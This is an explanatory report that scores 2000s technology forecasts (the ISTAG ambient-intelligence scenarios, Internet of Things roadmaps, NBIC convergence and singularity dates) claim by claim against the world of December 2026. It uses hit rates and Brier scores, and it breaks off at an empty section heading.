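# How well did 2000s forecasts of ambient intelligence, converging technologies and the singularity hold up?

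## Which forecasts are being scored, and how?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies will exist, what people will do with them, and when. Governments use it to decide which research to pay for, and companies use it to decide what to build. It was very common around 2000. Computers had been getting smaller and cheaper for decades, the web had reached ordinary households within a few years, and public bodies in Europe and America wanted to know what would come next. Between 1999 and about 2010, these bodies and a few well-known futurists published detailed forecasts of life in 2010, 2020 and later. Most of those dates have passed, so we can now compare the forecasts with the world of December 2026.

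Most of the relevant forecasts from the 2000s fall into four groups: ambient intelligence, the Internet of Things, converging technologies, and the singularity. The forecasters wrote for different readers and wanted different things from them, which affects how fairly the forecasts can be scored.

### Who made the forecasts, and what for

Ambient intelligence, a European idea, meant everyday surroundings that recognise people and respond to them through networked computers embedded in furniture, clothes, roads and even paint. The Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), which advised the European Commission on its information-technology research programme, put the idea into a vision statement in 1999. In May 2000 it commissioned a set of scenarios, which are stories of possible futures written to guide choices, with no probabilities attached. The Commission's institute for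 technology foresight in Seville developed them with about 35 experts. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) contains four, about a business traveller, a man whose digital double answers his phone calls, a commuter who shares rides and shops from her fridge door, and a study group in a room that knows its members. They were meant to focus the debate over what the Sixth Framework Programme, the European Union's next multi-year research budget, should fund. Some of the people describing this future also hoped to build it, since ISTAG's chairman came from the Italian engineering group Finmeccanica and the chairman of the scenario working group came from Philips.

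The Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that people or machines can identify, sense or control over a network, has two main texts in this period. Policy analysts at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, wrote the first, *The Internet of Things* (2005), for the governments meeting at the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis in November 2005. It promised that everything "from tires to toothbrushes" would come within communications range, and its last chapter dealt with how lifestyles might change over the following decade. It is a telecoms policy vision with only a loose ten-year horizon. The second, *Internet of Things in 2020* (2008), is a roadmap from the European Commission and EPoSS, a European technology platform for miniature "smart systems". It followed a meeting of more than 80 invited experts that the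 two organisations held in Brussels in February 2008, and it sorted expected developments into four columns: before 2010, 2010 to 2015, 2015 to 2020, and beyond 2020. Much of it relied on radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small tags that a reader can identify by radio.

The American group began with a December 2001 workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). It described NBIC convergence, the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and argued for a national science programme. Scientists, engineers and officials contributed essays setting out their visions, with a general horizon of about 20 years rather than a date for each item. Bainbridge later surveyed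 experts on possible applications.

The last group consists of dates for human-level AI and for the singularity, a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Its founding text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is older than the other forecasts and was presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with books in 1999 and 2005, which contain dated timelines, the easiest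 kind of forecast to score. He expected hardware and software to reach human level by 2029, and on the website for the 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave 2045 as the date of the singularity. The group also includes surveys of AI specialists from late in the decade, which give more cautious dates.

### The dispute over scoring scenarios

Some of this work perhaps should not be scored as forecasting. Ducatel and colleagues wrote that their scenarios "describe plausible futures, but are not predictions". They wanted to provoke "what if" games and help others draw up roadmaps, and in the preface the two ISTAG chairmen called scenario planning a tool "to help us invent our future". The 2002 NBIC report's editors qualified its visions differently, holding that they could come true within 20 years if the country made the right decisions and investments immediately.

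It is reasonable to accept such statements. A scenario is meant to help people think, and it can do that even if nothing in it happens. It can also change what it describes. If a story about intrusive sensors leads a parliament to pass a privacy law that keeps them out, the story has succeeded. It also makes little sense to mark a whole story right or wrong, because a story with many details is very likely to be wrong somewhere, even if each detail is sensible. Ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true.

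The ISTAG scenarios provide another reason not to score a story as a forecast. In the second story, set in 2010, a man named Dimitrios wears a device that recognises voices around him and holds conversations on his behalf. In a technical annex, Ducatel and colleagues explain that speech recognition of this sort in everyday surroundings was "not expected by 2010", because of trouble with spoken-language models, differences between voices, and background noise. Scoring the story as their forecast would attribute to them a belief that they had expressly denied.

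Despite the disclaimer, Ducatel and colleagues made statements about the future that can turn out right or wrong. One paragraph before writing "not predictions", they proposed time horizons for products to arrive on the market "around 2010". Their timeline, which they described as impressionistic, had common platforms for connecting devices arriving by 2003 or 2004 and a shift to part-nanoscale hardware in 2008 or 2009. In the preface they wrote that scenarios are not "traditional extrapolations from the present", but in the annex to the first story they wrote "we basically extrapolate the mobile business market". They also thought it "reasonable to suppose" that airports, hotels and hire-car firms might have made the necessary investments by 2010.

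Ducatel and colleagues explained that their four scenarios were complementary sketches of the same future with different emphases, so all four could have come true at once. This rules out one standard defence of scenarios that miss, which is that planners often write several rival futures, of which at most one can happen.

The ITU report presented a vision, but the BBC News story about it by Biddlecombe (2005) was headlined *UN predicts 'internet of things'*. The European Commission (2009) linked to both the ISTAG scenarios and the ITU report in the footnotes of its action plan for the Internet of Things. ISTAG kept ambient intelligence as a principal focus for research in a later report, written to inform the planning of the Sixth and Seventh Framework Programmes. Public money went towards this vision, so the people who paid can reasonably ask whether it was any good, even if its writers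 didn't call it a forecast.

The case for scoring these forecasts seems stronger than the case against, provided the scorer keeps to certain limits. The scorer should mark individual claims that can each be judged separately, never a whole story. Where a story and its technical annex disagree, the annex counts. A miss shows only that events turned out differently; whether the exercise was a waste is a separate question about research policy. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) took a similar approach in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They sorted AI predictions into types before judging them, and found expert judgement about AI timelines to be generally poor.

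An NBIC forecast that X will happen within 20 years if the country invests properly is false only if the country invested properly and X still didn't happen. The editors didn't say how much investment or which decisions would meet this condition, so a defender can explain away every miss by saying that the investment fell short. The practical solution is to drop the condition and ask whether X happened. This is a little hard on the editors, but a reader in 2002 who wanted to know what 2022 would look like had to guess about the investment too, and the forecast was useful to that reader only if it came true under the investment that actually occurred.

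### The scale of verdicts

Each claim gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| On time | By the forecast's own date, the kind of people the claim describes could use the thing in ordinary life |
| Late | They could not do so by that date, but they can by December 2026 |
| In another form | People get much the same benefit through a different device or arrangement |
| Not happened | Neither the thing nor a close substitute is in ordinary use |
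| Cannot be scored | The wording allows no test, or the date lies after December 2026 |

"Ordinary use" excludes laboratory demonstrations and trials. It does not require everyone to have the technology, unless the claim was about everyone. Each forecast is judged at its own date for timing, and again in December 2026 for whether the forecaster was right about the direction, even if the technology took far longer than expected. December 2026 is too early to judge some claims, because Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 and the end of Vinge's range are still ahead.

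The opening of the first ISTAG story is a convenient test. Maria, a business traveller, arrives in a country in the Far East wearing a single communications device, the "P-Com", on her wrist in place of a laptop, phone and organiser. She walks through immigration without stopping because the device handles the identity checks. Her hire car opens as she approaches and starts at the press of a button, without a key. The story is set around 2010, so the end of that year is a fair first date for judging it.

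The forecast of a wrist device had not come true by 2010. Business travellers had smartphones by then, but they carried them in a pocket and still brought a laptop. As of December 2026, the best verdict is "in another form", because phones have replaced tickets, payment cards and many keys, while smartwatches mostly serve as accessories to them. A stricter judge could choose "not happened", because Maria had given up her laptop and most people who give sales presentations have not.

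The car forecast is scored "in another form" for 2010 because several makers sold models that unlocked themselves and started at a button, but drivers still had to carry an electronic fob, which served as a key. By 2026 a phone or watch can replace the fob on many new cars, so the claim came true late, though more often for owners than for people hiring a car.

In 2010, travellers still could not pass through immigration without stopping. Some airports had automatic gates, but travellers had to stop at them while a machine checked their passport and face. A few airports, including Dubai's, now let registered passengers walk through a corridor where cameras recognise them. The score is again "in another form", because these airports identify travellers by their faces instead of the wrist device Ducatel and colleagues described.

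None of the three claims came true on time, but sixteen years later none of them looks foolish. A single accuracy score would not show both facts.

### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the hit rate, the share of scorable claims that came true by their date. Only a verdict of "on time" counts as a hit. Maria's three claims have a hit rate of zero.

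The hit rate doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who called it nearly certain has made a worse mistake than one who gave it a 50% chance. Where forecasters state probabilities, a scorer can check their calibration, which is how well those probabilities match the outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true.

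The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared difference between the probability stated for each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If a forecaster assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims and five come true, each success contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average, (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. If a second forecaster assigns 50% to each of the same claims, every claim contributes 0.25 whether or not it comes true, so the score is 0.25. The hit rate is five out of ten in both cases, but the second forecaster gets the better (lower) score because the first was overconfident.

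If a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every claim in a set, and a share *q* of them come true, the Brier score equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The difference between the two forecasters' scores comes from the first term, the penalty for bad calibration, which is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 for the overconfident forecaster and zero for the cautious one. The second term is 0.25 for both, and it remains as long as the forecaster cannot tell which claims are more likely to come true. The score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so stating more or less confidence than the claims warrant makes it worse.

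Good calibration alone is therefore not much of an achievement. The forecaster who said 50% ten times was perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which five events would happen. A third forecaster who gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the five that did not would score 0.01, and those forecasts would help someone decide how to divide a research budget.

Testing calibration also takes a fair number of claims. If a forecaster's 90% claims each have a 90% chance of coming true, and the outcomes are independent, five or fewer out of ten will come true only about once in 600 sets, so the result in the example would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Eight or fewer will come true in about one set in four, so that result would be very weak evidence of it. Outcomes in technology are also seldom independent. A dozen claims may all depend on the same cheap chip or radio standard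 and so succeed or fail together, in which case the twelve verdicts carry much less information than twelve independent ones would.

Hardly any of the forecasts from the 2000s state probabilities. A scorer can still work out a hit rate from the claims, dates and outcomes, but can't test calibration without stated probabilities to compare with the outcomes. Reading every "will" as 100% would make the score depend on a guess, because writers use the word for anything from a strong hunch to a certainty. Ten such claims with five successes would get a Brier score of 0.5, worse than either forecaster in the example. Vinge came closest to stating a probability when he gave an interval with "I'll be surprised", but he didn't say how surprised he would be. Even if he meant nine chances in ten, one outcome can't show whether a forecaster's nine-in-ten claims come true nine times in ten.

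### Where scoring goes wrong

Even a plain hit rate is easy to distort, most often because the forecasts are vaguely worded. The 2008 roadmap lists "smart living" among its expectations for 2015 to 2020, and people could disagree about whether that has arrived. Its last column, "beyond 2020", has no end date, so nothing in it can ever be scored as a failure. The singularity raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's definition of it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts found it unclear why the events he predicted for the mid-2040s would amount to such a transformation when those of the early 2030s would not. Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 is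 much easier to judge, because it has a date and a test. Vagueness can also be deliberate, as when ISTAG, in its later report, considered it unnecessary to define ambient intelligence more tightly.

The choice of claims matters nearly as much. Maria's car counts as one claim in the scoring above. If it were split into "the car opens without a key" and "the car starts at the press of a button", the second claim would be a hit in 2010, and the passage's hit rate would rise from none out of three to one out of four. Scoring only the memorable claims can move the rate further in either direction. The best protection is to choose a passage first and then score every testable statement in it, at roughly the same level of detail.

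The button start is also an example of a trivial claim, because luxury cars with that feature were on sale before 2001. Ambient intelligence as a whole was a riskier forecast, because most of the technologies it needed were not yet on the market (Punie, 2003). The Internet of Things offered other safe predictions. ITU's *The Brave New World of Smart Technologies*, a background article for the Tunis summit, described RFID tags already in use on toll roads, in Swiss ski passes, on marathon runners' shoes and in about 30,000 books of the Vatican Library. Forecasting in 2005 that such uses would spread took little foresight. Forecasting tags on the bottles of most drugs by 2007, the target that the US Food and Drug Administration had recommended to manufacturers, would have been risky. A hit rate counts both forecasts equally, so it is more informative when compared with the hit rate of a simple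 baseline, such as a forecaster who assumes that existing products will get cheaper and nothing else will change.

Hindsight bias is harder to notice. Ducatel and colleagues described the "P-Com" as a device worn on the wrist or in clothing. It would take spoken commands, because a keyboard would make it too big, and get most of its processing power from the network. Anyone who has owned a smartphone is likely to picture a smartphone when they read about it. It helps to define success before looking at what happened, but nobody can do that impartially with forecasts this old. This is a good reason to score "in another form" separately from "on time".

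Authors who grade their own forecasts tend to be similarly generous, because they know what they meant and give themselves credit for it even where their words didn't fully express it. Kurzweil published much higher marks for his own predictions than outside assessors gave them. An author's account is still useful for settling what an ambiguous sentence meant, but someone else should decide whether the prediction came true.

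## How much of Europe's ambient-intelligence vision came true?

The tables below divide the four ISTAG scenarios, including Maria's walk through the airport, into 32 claims, of which 31 can be scored. Only six of those (about 19%) had come true by 2010. By December 2026 another 16 had come true late or in another form, bringing the total to about 71%. Most of the substitutes run on a phone instead of the walls, fridges and public screens described in the stories.

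The table lists eight claims from each story, taken from the short version at the front of the report by Ducatel and colleagues, with closely related details combined in one row. Much of the evidence for 2026 comes from *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (Eden, 2026), a blog post that reviewed the same stories almost line by line on the report's 25th anniversary in February 2026. Eden considered only how things stood in 2026, so he gave the same credit to a technology that arrived in 2009 as to one that arrived in 2025.

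### Maria, the business traveller

| Claim | 2010 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrist device replaces laptop, phone and organiser | Not happened | In another form | Phones do much of the work, but most business travellers still pack a laptop. |
| She passes immigration without stopping | Not happened | In another form | A few airports recognise registered travellers by face; elsewhere most people still stop at a gate or desk. |
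| Her hire car opens and starts without a key | In another form | Late | Drivers carried an electronic fob in 2010; phones now unlock many cars, including some hire cars. |
| The city's own system guides her through traffic | In another form | In another form | Private companies, not city governments, provide the guidance. |
| Her software agent strikes a deal with the agents of the hotel and the car-hire firm | Not happened | Not happened | Assistants can book and pay, but they do not ordinarily bargain with a hotel's software. |
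| Her daughter's call comes through the car's audio system | On time | On time | Hands-free calling was ordinary in cars by 2010. |
| Her hotel room adopts her preferred temperature, lighting and media | Not happened | Not happened | Guests keep their music and video on their phones, as Eden points out, and set the thermostat themselves. |
| An agent adapts her sales presentation to local tastes and language | Not happened | Late | Eden judged that templates and language models now do this well enough. |

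The table leaves out four smaller details. A filter for urgent messages and a file kept on a secure company server were available by 2010. Maria could also have made her video call home by then, but on a laptop rather than the hotel's "video wall". The heart monitor that tells her to rest came late, with fitness bands and smartwatches. Adding all four would raise Maria's hits from one of eight to three of twelve, and the hit rate for the whole set from 19% to 23%.

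Ducatel and colleagues were more cautious about Maria in their annex than in the story. They expected coverage to be "very patchy", with "deserts" between the well-equipped airports and hotels where she might have only a basic mobile signal, and they thought she would still have to carry several devices most of the time. Anyone who read only the story would have seen a much bolder forecast than its writers believed. In the annex they also described a wrist device that gets most of its processing power from the network, over a radio link of perhaps 20 megabits per second. This was a good guess, since the upgraded 3G networks of 2010 had a theoretical peak of about 21, although users usually got far less.

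### Dimitrios and his digital double

Dimitrios, who works for a food company, wears a "Digital Me", or D-Me, which handles his calls while he has coffee with his boss.

| Claim | 2010 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worn device learns about him and acts on his behalf | Not happened | In another form | Assistants on phones use people's email and calendars to run errands for them. |
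| It answers his calls in a copy of his voice and accent | Not happened | In another form | Phones can answer and question callers, usually in a stock voice. |
| It talks to his wife, judges how urgent her call is, and decides when to interrupt him | Not happened | Not happened | Call screening mostly leaves this decision to the owner. |
| It helps a stranger who has left his heart medicine at home, without revealing who Dimitrios is | Not happened | In another form | The stranger can ask his own phone for the nearest pharmacy. |
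| A pre-arranged tone tells him that a call matters | On time | On time | Phones already had separate ringtones for chosen callers. |
| Public "Displayphones" replace most carried phones | Not happened | Not happened | People carry their own phones, and payphones have almost vanished. |
| The device finds a child in Egypt to help with his son's homework within ten minutes | Not happened | Not happened | No ordinary service matches children with strangers abroad on request. |
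| The two children talk by video with live translation | Not happened | Late | Video calls were common in 2010; live spoken translation came later. |

This story had the most misses in 2010. Five of its claims depend on a machine that understands speech in everyday surroundings: the learning device, the answered calls, the conversation with his wife, the stranger's spoken request, and the translation. Ducatel and colleagues had ruled out such a machine for 2010 in their annex. If the annex takes precedence over the story, these five claims should not count as misses, and the overall hit rate rises to six out of 26, or 23%.

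Eden's verdict on Maria's personal agent was "Not even close", and he thought a system that learns from its owner and can be trusted to reply was also far off. He was writing in February 2026, and the products changed quickly after that. Google introduced its agent as Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google was making it free in six countries.

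Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, asked the agent to book a service for the family car. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), it found the two nearest dealerships, phoned both at once, waited on hold, made an appointment and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. It can also buy things, within a spending limit the user sets. Meta sells something similar. Keverenge's *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026) reports that paying American users of Meta's assistant, Muse, can have it phone businesses, and that a rival, Grok Bot, can phone individuals who have agreed to it.

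Agents of this kind are well past "not even close", though the evidence has limits. Google chose to publicise the dealership call. The phone calls are also less widely available than the rest of the product. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, found that they work only in the United States, and not in five of its states. The agents also still make mistakes on the phone. LiveNews.co.nz (2026), in *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls*, carried a press release in which the head of AI Rudder, which makes calling software, explained how an agent can misunderstand a restaurant host. The host murmurs "mm-hmm" to agree, and the agent stops talking as if she had asked a question. Then she says "Tuesday at… let me check", and the agent accepts a time she never offered. AI Rudder was advertising its own remedy, so it had a reason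 to emphasise the problem, but the failure is believable.

None of these products does quite what the D-Me did. The D-Me takes incoming calls and speaks in Dimitrios's voice, whereas Gemini makes outgoing calls and immediately tells the business that it is an AI. According to Foroudian (2026), in *Hai AI phone call assistant*, Hai Call, which was still in testing in December 2026, also discloses that it is an AI and never poses as its user. Cloned voices are already convincing, so technology is no longer the main obstacle to a voice double. Eden called voice cloning "almost out of the uncanny valley", but he doubted that people wanted a voice double and thought most would rather send a quick text. Ducatel and colleagues anticipated this reluctance. In the annex, Dimitrios's wife hates the D-Me, suspects him of living parallel lives, and would much prefer to have him on the phone.

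On errands, Eden's judgement was therefore out of date within nine months. His judgement still holds for agents that bargain with other agents, and for a double that decides which callers may interrupt its owner. He seems too strict about the old stranger's medicine. He wrote "We're nowhere close to this", which is true of one person's device quietly advising another's, but he also asked why the old man's device wouldn't look the answer up online. People can now do that, so the old man could get the advice without Dimitrios.

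Eden's review already classed live translation as a success. By late 2026 it is an ordinary feature of video-calling software, and both Google Meet and Microsoft Teams offer it for speech.

### Carmen's commute and shopping

Carmen's story covers one working day in a city with sensors in its roads, vehicles and goods.

| Claim | 2010 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken request finds her a driver already going her way, whom she pays automatically | Not happened | In another form | Ride-hailing apps send a professional driver and charge the passenger's card. |
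| Her fridge shows a recipe, spots the missing ingredients and takes the order | In another form | In another form | Shoppers ordered groceries from a computer in 2010 and mostly use a phone now. |
| Tags on all goods let her follow her order and approve alternatives | Not happened | In another form | Shopping apps show progress and offer substitutes without a radio tag on every item. |
| A locked box keeps her shopping after the shop has closed | On time | On time | DHL already ran parcel lockers across Germany; Amazon's followed in 2011. |
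| The car's guidance system finds a way round an accident | On time | On time | Navigation devices with live traffic information were on sale. |
| The car senses a bicycle at a junction and alerts the driver | Not happened | Late | Volvo introduced cyclist detection in 2013, and many makers now offer it. |
| The city lowers the top speed of every vehicle when pollution is high | Not happened | Not happened | Some roads have variable speed limits, but cities do not control engines. |
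| The car pays a toll automatically on entering the centre | On time | On time | Singapore, London and Stockholm all charged drivers electronically by 2010. |

The Carmen scenario has the best record of the four, as three of its claims came true on time and only one never happened. The hits were not all exact. DHL's lockers held parcels rather than chilled groceries, and customers normally paid in advance, whereas Carmen pays when she opens the box. Eden thought the box was "pretty much how the Amazon Locker works", which seems fair.

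The shared ride arrived in a different form that keeps much of the benefit. In the story, Carmen travels with another commuter who has a spare seat, and the scheme is meant to put fewer cars on the road. A hailing app gives the passenger a lift, the driver's position on a map and automatic payment, but the driver is making the journey for the money, so the car is an extra one. Carmen would get something close to the service the story described, but the city wouldn't get the reduction in traffic, so a scorer who put traffic first would mark the claim "not happened".

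City-wide engine control is the one clear failure in the story. Eden called this passage "half-and-half" because he judged it together with the toll, which was a success. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that warns the driver about speeding or limits the car's speed, but the driver can override it. Ducatel and colleagues had wondered whether the story involved too much "social engineering", and what pressures would persuade people to accept such limits on their freedom of movement. People did accept much of what Carmen accepts, including online shopping, road charges and, after 2020, regular work from home, but they have not accepted city control of their engines.

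### Annette and Solomon's study room

The last story takes place in an "Ambient for Social Learning", a room like a hotel foyer where an environmental studies group meets. The group has a human mentor, but the room, called "the ambient", talks to the members and organises their work.

| Claim | 2010 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room reads members' diaries and schedules who should meet | In another form | In another form | Shared calendars and online polls find a time, but a person still arranges the meeting. |
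| It discusses Annette's assignment with her and plans her day's study | Not happened | In another form | Chatbots can discuss homework and suggest what to do next, on a screen. |
| With Solomon's permission, it gets his learning history from a system that knows him | Not happened | Not happened | Learners have no trusted profile that moves with them between services. |
| It synchronises itself with the group's mental states | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | The wording allows no test. |
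| It projects 3-D scenes that change to illustrate her points | Not happened | In another form | Software can produce new visualisations on request, on ordinary flat screens. |
| An expert thousands of miles away joins the discussion | On time | On time | Video calls made this ordinary by 2010. |
| It works out with the mentor where he should spend his time | Not happened | Not happened | Teachers have software for parts of this, but no room that runs the day with them. |
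| It arranges a concert with players at distant sites | Not happened | Not happened | Network delay still makes this a job for specialists. |

Parts of the tutoring came true, but the room did not. Eden thought a demonstration of Annette's conversation "would wow people" even in 2026. He wrote that language models could manage some of it convincingly, but that nobody had connected them to anything complex enough. Annette's tutor remembers last night's homework, knows when she is free, sees how her work could help the others, and checks its plans with the mentor. A student with a chatbot gets the conversation but usually has to handle the rest. Ducatel and colleagues expected this difficulty, writing that the main challenge was learning how to combine the technologies usefully, however hard each might be, and that nobody could draw up a blueprint for the result.

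### The counts, and ISTAG's own ranking

Each claim appears once in the upper part of this table, under its story, and once in the lower part, under its type.

| | Scorable claims | On time | Late | In another form | Not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dimitrios | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Carmen | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Annette and Solomon | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **All stories** | **31** | **6** | **4** | **12** | **9** |
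| Communication between people | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Travel and delivery | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Devices and rooms | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Software that acts for the user | 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The 71% total depends heavily on how much credit a substitute deserves. Only ten of the 31 claims, about 32%, have come true as Ducatel and colleagues described them. The other twelve successes came true "in another form", and a stricter judge could reasonably reject several of them, for example by deciding that shopping by phone doesn't count as a form of the smart fridge.

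Claims about devices and rooms did worst in one respect, because none of the five came true as described. The wrist computer, the responsive hotel room, the public phones, the fridge and the 3-D projections made this a vision of intelligent surroundings rather than useful software. None of the eleven claims about software acting for its user had come true by 2010 either, but six of them describe things people can now use in some form. Three of those six, the agent that runs errands, the tutor and the adapted sales presentation, became available only with the language models of the 2020s.

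The six hits are less impressive because a forecaster who simply expected existing products to spread would have got five of them and made none of the 25 mistakes. Hands-free car calls, personal ringtones, video conferences, electronic road tolls and car navigation that could receive traffic news all existed by 2001. Only the lockers were new, since DHL began testing them in Germany at about the time the report came out. But that forecaster would also have missed the 16 claims that came true late or in another form, so the scenarios were a much better guide to direction than to timing.

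Ducatel and colleagues ranked the four stories by how soon each could happen. They considered Maria's "relatively early" and Dimitrios's also near. They thought Carmen's was further off, mainly because it needed large public infrastructure and changes in behaviour, and Annette and Solomon's was "probably the furthest out". The counts fit this order except for Carmen's story. By December 2026, six of Maria's eight claims had come true in some form, as had five of Dimitrios's eight and four of Annette and Solomon's seven. Seven of Carmen's eight had come true, and her story also had the most claims that had come true in 2010. The ranking mistake looks larger in the annex on her story, where Ducatel and colleagues wrote that it might be the furthest away of all four.

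Their reasoning about Carmen was partly right. Engine control, the claim in her story that most needed public infrastructure and consent, is the one that failed. Most of the others turned out not to need a rebuilt city, because companies could deliver them through phones and ordinary vehicles. The ranking is a weak test, though, because each story has only seven or eight claims. Changing one verdict would put Maria level with Dimitrios or Carmen.

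### The dated technical expectations

Behind the stories lay a short list of dated expectations about the technology, and these are easier to score.

The report's first dated forecast was that services combining Bluetooth with ADSL broadband would appear at the beginning of 2002, around the same time as "true" third-generation mobile networks. NTT DoCoMo opened such a network in Japan in October 2001, but the report was about Europe, where the first large commercial launches came in 2003. The mobile part of the forecast was therefore about a year too early.

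Common platforms, which would let many kinds of device work together on many networks, were forecast for around 2003 or 2004. The experts regarded them as a key requirement, but they did not arrive. In 2016 Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui wrote in *Technologies and Applications for Active and Assisted Living* that several initiatives had tried to make such devices interoperable, but none had yet succeeded. Ten years later Eden still found "very little standardisation" and thought most of the scenarios would already be possible with enough open standards. This was the most damaging of the missed forecasts that had dates, because the stories assume that Maria's device can connect to any car, hotel or border post.

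The experts expected manufacturers to be moving from micro-scale to "hybrid nano-micro devices" in 2008 or 2009. Ordinary chips reached the nanoscale by steady shrinking. By 2008 Intel was selling processors made with a 45-nanometre process, well under the 100 nanometres usually taken as the upper limit of nanotechnology. If that is all the forecast meant, it came true early. But Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty would be connecting components at the two scales, which suggests they meant a new kind of device rather than a smaller version of the old one. The fairest verdict is that the forecast came true in another form.

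The report forecast that self-assembling nanotechnology, in which components arrange themselves into working structures, would reach the market from around 2015. This has not happened in the sense the report intended. Chipmakers have experimented with materials that form patterns by themselves, but they still make circuits mainly by printing them with light. The experts hedged their forecast with "probably" and "potential", and they were looking nearly fifteen years ahead.

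In the annexes, Ducatel and colleagues continued Maria's story by asking readers to imagine that an "Agent Technology Mark-up Language" appeared in 2004 and set off a boom in start-ups like that of the dot-coms. In their scenario, American firms captured the boom because they led in agent technology and had easier access to risk capital. No such language appeared in 2004, but the passage opens with "we might imagine", so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast. The scenario still describes rather well what happened twenty years later. Gemini now makes purchases through a shared standard called the Agent Payments Protocol, according to Newsroom America, and the companies selling the best-known agents are American.

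The best technical forecast was that speech recognition would not soon work in everyday surroundings. Apple's Siri arrived only in 2011, and Amazon's Echo, the first widely sold speaker that could pick out a command from across a room, in 2014. Even in 2026, Eden wrote that turning speech into text "mostly works" but relies on people learning how to talk to the machine. The experts had identified specific obstacles to speech recognition that they did not expect anyone to overcome within ten years. They gave no comparable reasons for expecting common platforms by 2004.

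### What other reviewers concluded

People in the field had begun to postpone the date before 2010. Aarts and Encarnação (2006), in *Into Ambient Intelligence*, described ambient intelligence as a vision for 2010 to 2020 and wrote that bringing all of it into daily life "still requires a major effort". Bicycle detection and some form of live translation were available by 2020, and so, on a generous reading, were phones that unlock cars. Counting all three still gives only nine hits out of 31.

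A year before the deadline, Jean-Claude Burgelman, one of the report's five compilers, admitted in *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict* (2009) that the date would be missed and that people still did not live in surroundings that helped them without being asked. He still judged the technological vision to have been "on the mark". He thought the only remaining bottlenecks were batteries and software that could anticipate people's needs, and he expected the growth of user-made content on the web to solve the software problem soon. That problem was only partly solved, and not until the mid-2020s. Eden's list of complaints in 2026 still included short battery life.

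Burgelman acknowledged that hardly anyone in 2000 had foreseen that ordinary users would supply so much of the web's content. He called the vision "too blinkered" because it treated people as individual customers for services. A table of verdicts cannot show an omission like this because it includes only what the forecasters mentioned.

Researchers outside the original group were less satisfied. José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) argued in *Ambient Intelligence* that the ISTAG vision should stop being the main driver of research in the field. According to *AmI Innovation Narrative*, they had expected to find lasting principles and solved problems after ten years, but found that much of the effort still went into building technology for the original scenarios, "very often from scratch".

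Markopoulos (2016) argued that people were already largely living in an era of ambient intelligence, although "true intelligence" remained elusive. Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui, writing the same year, found that users had adopted the technology much more slowly than expected. In many Western countries, they wrote, the only devices in general use around the home were smoke or gas detectors and heating controls, most of them "far from being 'smart'". Yet they also recognised the services of Amazon, Skype, Dropbox and Fitbit in the old stories. The two assessments are compatible if Markopoulos was thinking mainly of what people could do by then, and Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui of what people's homes could do.

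Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui also recalled a follow-up roadmap, which the same Seville institute helped to publish a couple of years after the scenarios and which listed technologies that would be in wide use by 2015. Satellite navigation, mobile networks beyond 3G and screens larger than 50 inches were all common by then. Natural real-time translation and software written mostly by machines were not, though both seem much more plausible in 2026 than they did in 2015. A personal computer that runs for over a year on a small battery is still a long way off. As with the scenarios, the forecasts that came true on time mostly described extensions of products already on the market, and those that needed a machine to understand language came true about a decade late.

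## Why did phones and cloud services take the place of intelligent rooms?

Ducatel and colleagues often predicted correctly what people would want to do, but they expected furniture, cars and buildings to supply much of the computing. Phones and distant data centres supplied it instead, mainly, it seems, because people were willing to buy phones but hardly anyone would pay to rebuild their surroundings.

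### The two designs

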